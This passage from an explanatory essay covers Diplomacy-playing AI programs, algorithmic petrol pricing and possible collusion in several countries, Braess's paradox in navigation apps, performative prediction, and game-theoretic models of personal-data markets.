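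Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a model of how people play. They first trained a network to imitate moves from human games. They then assumed that each player wants a high score but also tends to stick to human habits. Such a player chooses act *a* with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitator would choose it, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ is the strength of habit. Suppose people make one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the player makes the better move 22% of the time. With λ = 0.1 the figure is 40%, and with λ = 0.01 it is over 99.9%.

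The program Diplodocus has no measure of how strong each player's habits are, so it models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ. It calculates how such players would respond to one another, then chooses its own move with a very low λ. The researchers trained two versions, which differed in the types of players they modeled. For comparison, they also built BRBot, which learned a best response to players who only imitate.

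The three approaches resemble positions in the 1982 dispute. DORA computes an equilibrium, as Harsanyi recommended for players who expect each other to be rational. BRBot predicts people's behaviour from their record and maximises expected value, as Kadane and Larkey recommended. Diplodocus models the other players as partly rational and partly habitual, which is close to Rothkopf's proposal for modelling rival bidders.

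In a 200-game tournament, each program played 50 games against six people at a time. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts. They knew each game included one program but not which player it was. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

| Program | Average score against people | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score against a mix of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
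| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

The tournament against people gives fairly good evidence that self-play alone does worse. Its standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, too large to separate BRBot from Diplodocus. The games against other programs can separate them, since their standard errors are only about 1 point. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the difference to BRBot having learned to rely on the imitator's blunders, which are more frequent than people's. Starting from human games wasn't enough either, because programs that began as imitators drifted away from human conventions during ordinary self-play.

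Later in 2022 Meta, the company behind Diplodocus, presented Cicero, which also negotiated in English and finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online league. These programs are now dated. Each was built for one game, whereas general language models played the invented card, board and market games in the 2026 tests described earlier. Those tests ranked models by their results against each other, so a high rank doesn't show that a model cooperates well with people. Language models do have one advantage over DORA, since they learned from human writing and so start with many human conventions.

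### Petrol stations that adopt the same kind of software

Pricing programs also face rivals that respond to them, but researchers cannot replay a real market. The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), covers German petrol stations, where software that learns from its past prices became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change immediately, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they did not know which stations used the software.

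They inferred this from sudden changes in stations' behavior. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describes the four behaviors they tracked: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to changes in the oil price, and how it responded to changes in the local weather. For each behavior, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

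A second difficulty was that a good new manager might both adopt the software and raise a station's margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's headquarters doesn't base its decision on one station's manager.

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, and in markets with two or three stations, only if every station adopted the software. Estimates of the increase vary between versions of the study. In an early draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both stations in a two-station market adopted, and did not change when only one did. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, while the announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024)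 gives 30%. A trial of the software at one station, with its rivals still setting prices by hand, could therefore have shown no increase.

Once every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, the stations were more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely than before to follow a price rise. Immediate matching can keep prices high by making cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 a day. One lowers its price by 2 cents and takes 800 litres of the other's daily sales. It earns €144 a day until its rival matches the cut, after which each earns €80. Both return to the old price ten days after the first cut. If the rival took five days to respond, the first station gains 5 × 44 − 5 × 20 = €120. If the rival responded within minutes, the first station loses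 almost €200.

Neither station can profit from starting a price war if both use fast software. If only one does, the slower station has no reason to cut its price but the faster one still does, which would explain why one adopter was not enough. A program that assumes its rival's price is fixed would cut its own price in either case.

### What prices cannot reveal

The German results fit several explanations. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts. The 2021 draft found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, which is consistent with slow learning. But a fixed rule to match every cut, or managers who gradually changed the software's settings, would also discourage cuts without the programs learning. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay show that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices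 even in a competitive equilibrium.

A shared supplier could also produce the effect. If all the stations in a market send their data to one company, its software can coordinate their prices without any strategy on the stations' part. Clark and Ershov say they could not observe which software each station used, so they could not tell markets with one supplier from markets with several.

Shared software can weaken competition even if it passes no information between rivals. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to set a separate price for each customer. Suppose, for example, that each firm's program classifies half of customers as willing to pay a lot and quotes them €20 instead of €10. If the two programs classify customers independently, a customer gets at least one €10 offer three-quarters of the time, and her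 lowest offer averages €12.50. If both firms use the same program and data, she gets a €10 offer only half the time, and the average rises to €15. The firms have not agreed on anything, but their programs make the same mistakes, so neither firm can win a customer by undercutting the other when it misjudges what she will pay.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) supplies some of the missing information because it has data on exactly which Swedish stations used which software in 2021–2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German study, since stations that adopt AI when few others have will mostly face rivals without it. Three of the four major Swedish chains used simpler, rule-based programs from outside suppliers. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded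 to price cuts faster than people did.

In Brazil, many petrol stations used software from one company, Aprix, that combined their private sales data with rivals' public prices. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) reports that the competition authority's economists compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same towns. They linked the software to increases of 0.02 to 0.03 reais a litre for petrol, or about half a US cent. Adopters in the German draft had a similar average increase of 0.6 euro cents. The Brazilian economists warned that other factors could have caused the difference, and they did not know when each station had adopted the software. Aprix settled in April 2026 without a ruling on whether it had broken the law.

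The company had almost certainly thought about strategy. Its brochure explained the prisoner's dilemma to station owners, and its online seminars advised them that "lowering price almost never pays off". But this advertising is not evidence of what the algorithm did, and managers had to approve every price it recommended. In a similar case in California, plaintiffs filed a lawsuit in June 2026 accusing station owners of colluding through software called Kalibrate. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one of Kalibrate's tools helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at once. No court has yet tested these claims.

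People can also coordinate without any such tool. In September 2026, Norway's competition authority said that fuel chains there raise prices together once or twice a week by watching each other (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Konkurransetilsynet*, 2026), although the industry's association rejects this. Rising prices in a market that uses pricing software are therefore weak evidence that the software caused them. To find out whether it did, a researcher would need to know which program each station used, what data the program received and how it responded when a rival cut prices.

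### Good advice for one driver

Navigation apps influence traffic much as pricing software influences a market. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of its streets to outside drivers at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. The episode shows that apps can move a lot of traffic, but not whether commuters as a whole saved time, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same rush hour without the apps.

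In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a paradox that shows how everyone could lose. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route is a narrow bridge followed by a wide road, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow bridge. A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A bridge takes 1 minute for every 100 cars that use it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

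Now an app finds a side street that leads from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second and takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to take this route crosses both bridges and arrives in 40 minutes, saving 25. If the app sends all 4,000 drivers this way, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than before the app found the street. No driver can do better by ignoring the app, because taking a wide road instead of either bridge would make the trip 85 minutes.

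Private recommendations don't help here, because if the app sent half the drivers along each of the old routes, any of them could save time by taking the side street. As in the prisoner's dilemma, one choice is best whatever the others do, so the drivers need a toll or a closed street to get back to 65 minutes. Jordan says in the interview with Thriving on Overload that a good highway designer considers the sum of everyone's travel times, even if this slows some people down.

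### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An app's forecasts can also change the traffic they describe. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction. People react to a published forecast, and their reactions produce the data the forecaster uses to make the next one. A forecast is stable if it is still the best one for the data it produces.

Consider again the 1,000 drivers who choose between the highway and the back road. When 450 take the highway, both trips average 51 minutes. Suppose that 25 more drivers choose the highway for every minute by which the app's forecast for it is below 51. Each extra 100 cars add 2 minutes, so a forecast of *f* minutes produces an actual time of 51 + 0.5 × (51 − f). The forecast is stable when

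f = 51 + 0.5 × (51 − f), which gives f = 51.

If the app first announces 42 minutes, the time for an empty highway, the trip takes 55.5. If it announces 55.5 the next day, the trip takes 48.75, and then 52.1 on the day after that. As the app repeats each day's result as the next day's forecast, the forecast gradually approaches 51. But this method fails if drivers react too strongly. If 75 drivers respond to each extra minute in the forecast instead of 25, the errors grow, and a forecast of 50 leads to a trip of 52.5, then 48.75, then 54.4.

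Sometimes no stable forecast exists, as at El Farol when everyone trusts the same forecast of attendance.

A stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one for the group. Total travel time is lowest with 475 drivers on the highway, but to get that many, the app would have to forecast a 50-minute trip that would actually take 51.5 minutes. In this example, no single public forecast can both be accurate and minimise total travel time. Misleading drivers would save only 25 minutes in total across 1,000 people, and they might stop trusting the app.

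### A market with three layers

Jordan wants engineers to plan for such reactions when they design a system. One of his main examples is a market for personal data. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which a user shares data with platforms in return for services, and the platforms can sell the data to a buyer such as an advertiser. Each platform she joins receives her data with a little noise added, and adds more noise to protect her privacy before selling it. The user, the platforms and the buyer move in a fixed order.

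1. Each platform decides whether to offer its service and how much noise it will add to any data it sells.
2. The user decides which platforms to join.
3. The platforms set their prices.
4. The buyer decides whose data to buy.

The user wants good service but loses when the buyer learns about her. The buyer wants accurate data at a low price. The platform gains from serving the user and from selling her data, but has to pay to run the service.

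Fallah and colleagues solve the model backwards, starting with the buyer's decision. A simplified version with one platform shows why. Suppose the service is worth 4 to the user, and she loses 1 for each unit of information that reaches the buyer. The platform can charge the buyer the full value of each unit, which is 2. It also gains 3 from serving her, and the service costs it 6. If the platform assumed she would join, it would sell as much as it could, say 10 units, and expect a profit of 3 + 20 − 6 = 17. But she would then refuse to join. If the platform anticipates her refusal, it adds enough noise to limit the leak to 4 units, the most she will accept, which leaves her with a utility of zero and the platform with a profit of 3 + 8 − 6 = 5.

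The same method shows what would happen under different laws. The next table compares this platform with one whose service costs only 2.

| Rule | User's utility, service costs 6 | Platform's profit, service costs 6 | User's utility, service costs 2 | Platform's profit, service costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| At most 2 units leaked | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| No sale of data | 0 | closes, to avoid losing 3 | 4 | 1 |

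A ban on selling data is best for the user if the service is cheap to run, but if it is expensive, the platform closes and the user gets nothing. Fallah and colleagues prove similar results for any number of platforms. A ban is best for users only if all the platforms have low costs. If some have high costs, users do better with a required minimum level of noise, and better still if the ban applies to low-cost platforms and the noise requirement to the rest. Someone who assumed that platforms would keep operating as before would recommend a ban in every case.

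As more platforms compete, the buyer gains but the user may not, because each platform can charge only for what its data add to the others'. Fallah and colleagues prove these results for a model and do not test them on a real data market. They cite a study which found that the number of new apps fell by half after Europe's privacy law took effect, which fits their warning about driving out small firms.

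### Could one system work it all out?

Jordan argues that a central system can't simply collect enough data to work out the best arrangement for every user, platform and buyer and tell them what to do, because some of the most important facts are private and people have reasons to hide them. A worker knows better than an employer how good she is, and may exaggerate to get higher pay. Collecting more data reduces ordinary sampling error, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest.

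Jordan's remedy is to offer a menu of options, so that people reveal what they know by what they choose. Airlines do this with business and economy class. Jordan applies the idea to a marketplace that tests products before it accepts them. Suppose the test passes 5% of bad products, and an accepted product earns its supplier 300. If entering the test costs 10, a supplier with a bad product expects to gain 0.05 × 300 − 10 = 5, so it is worth entering. If the fee is 20, the same supplier expects to lose 5 and stays away, while a supplier whose good product has an 80% chance of passing still expects to gain 220. The higher fee screens out products that suppliers know are bad, without the marketplace having to identify them.

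This is a good reason to think that data alone is not enough. The marketplace can still choose its fee by maximising expected value, like the guard comparing rules for choosing doors, provided it predicts how suppliers will respond to each fee.

Jordan's reply is also weaker when people's behaviour reveals what they know. Drivers do not have to tell a navigation app where they are, and German petrol stations have to publish their prices. A system with years of data on someone may be able to predict how much she would pay for a faster route, even if she would never say so. But if she realises that it charges her more when she seems to be in a hurry, she has a reason to seem less hurried.
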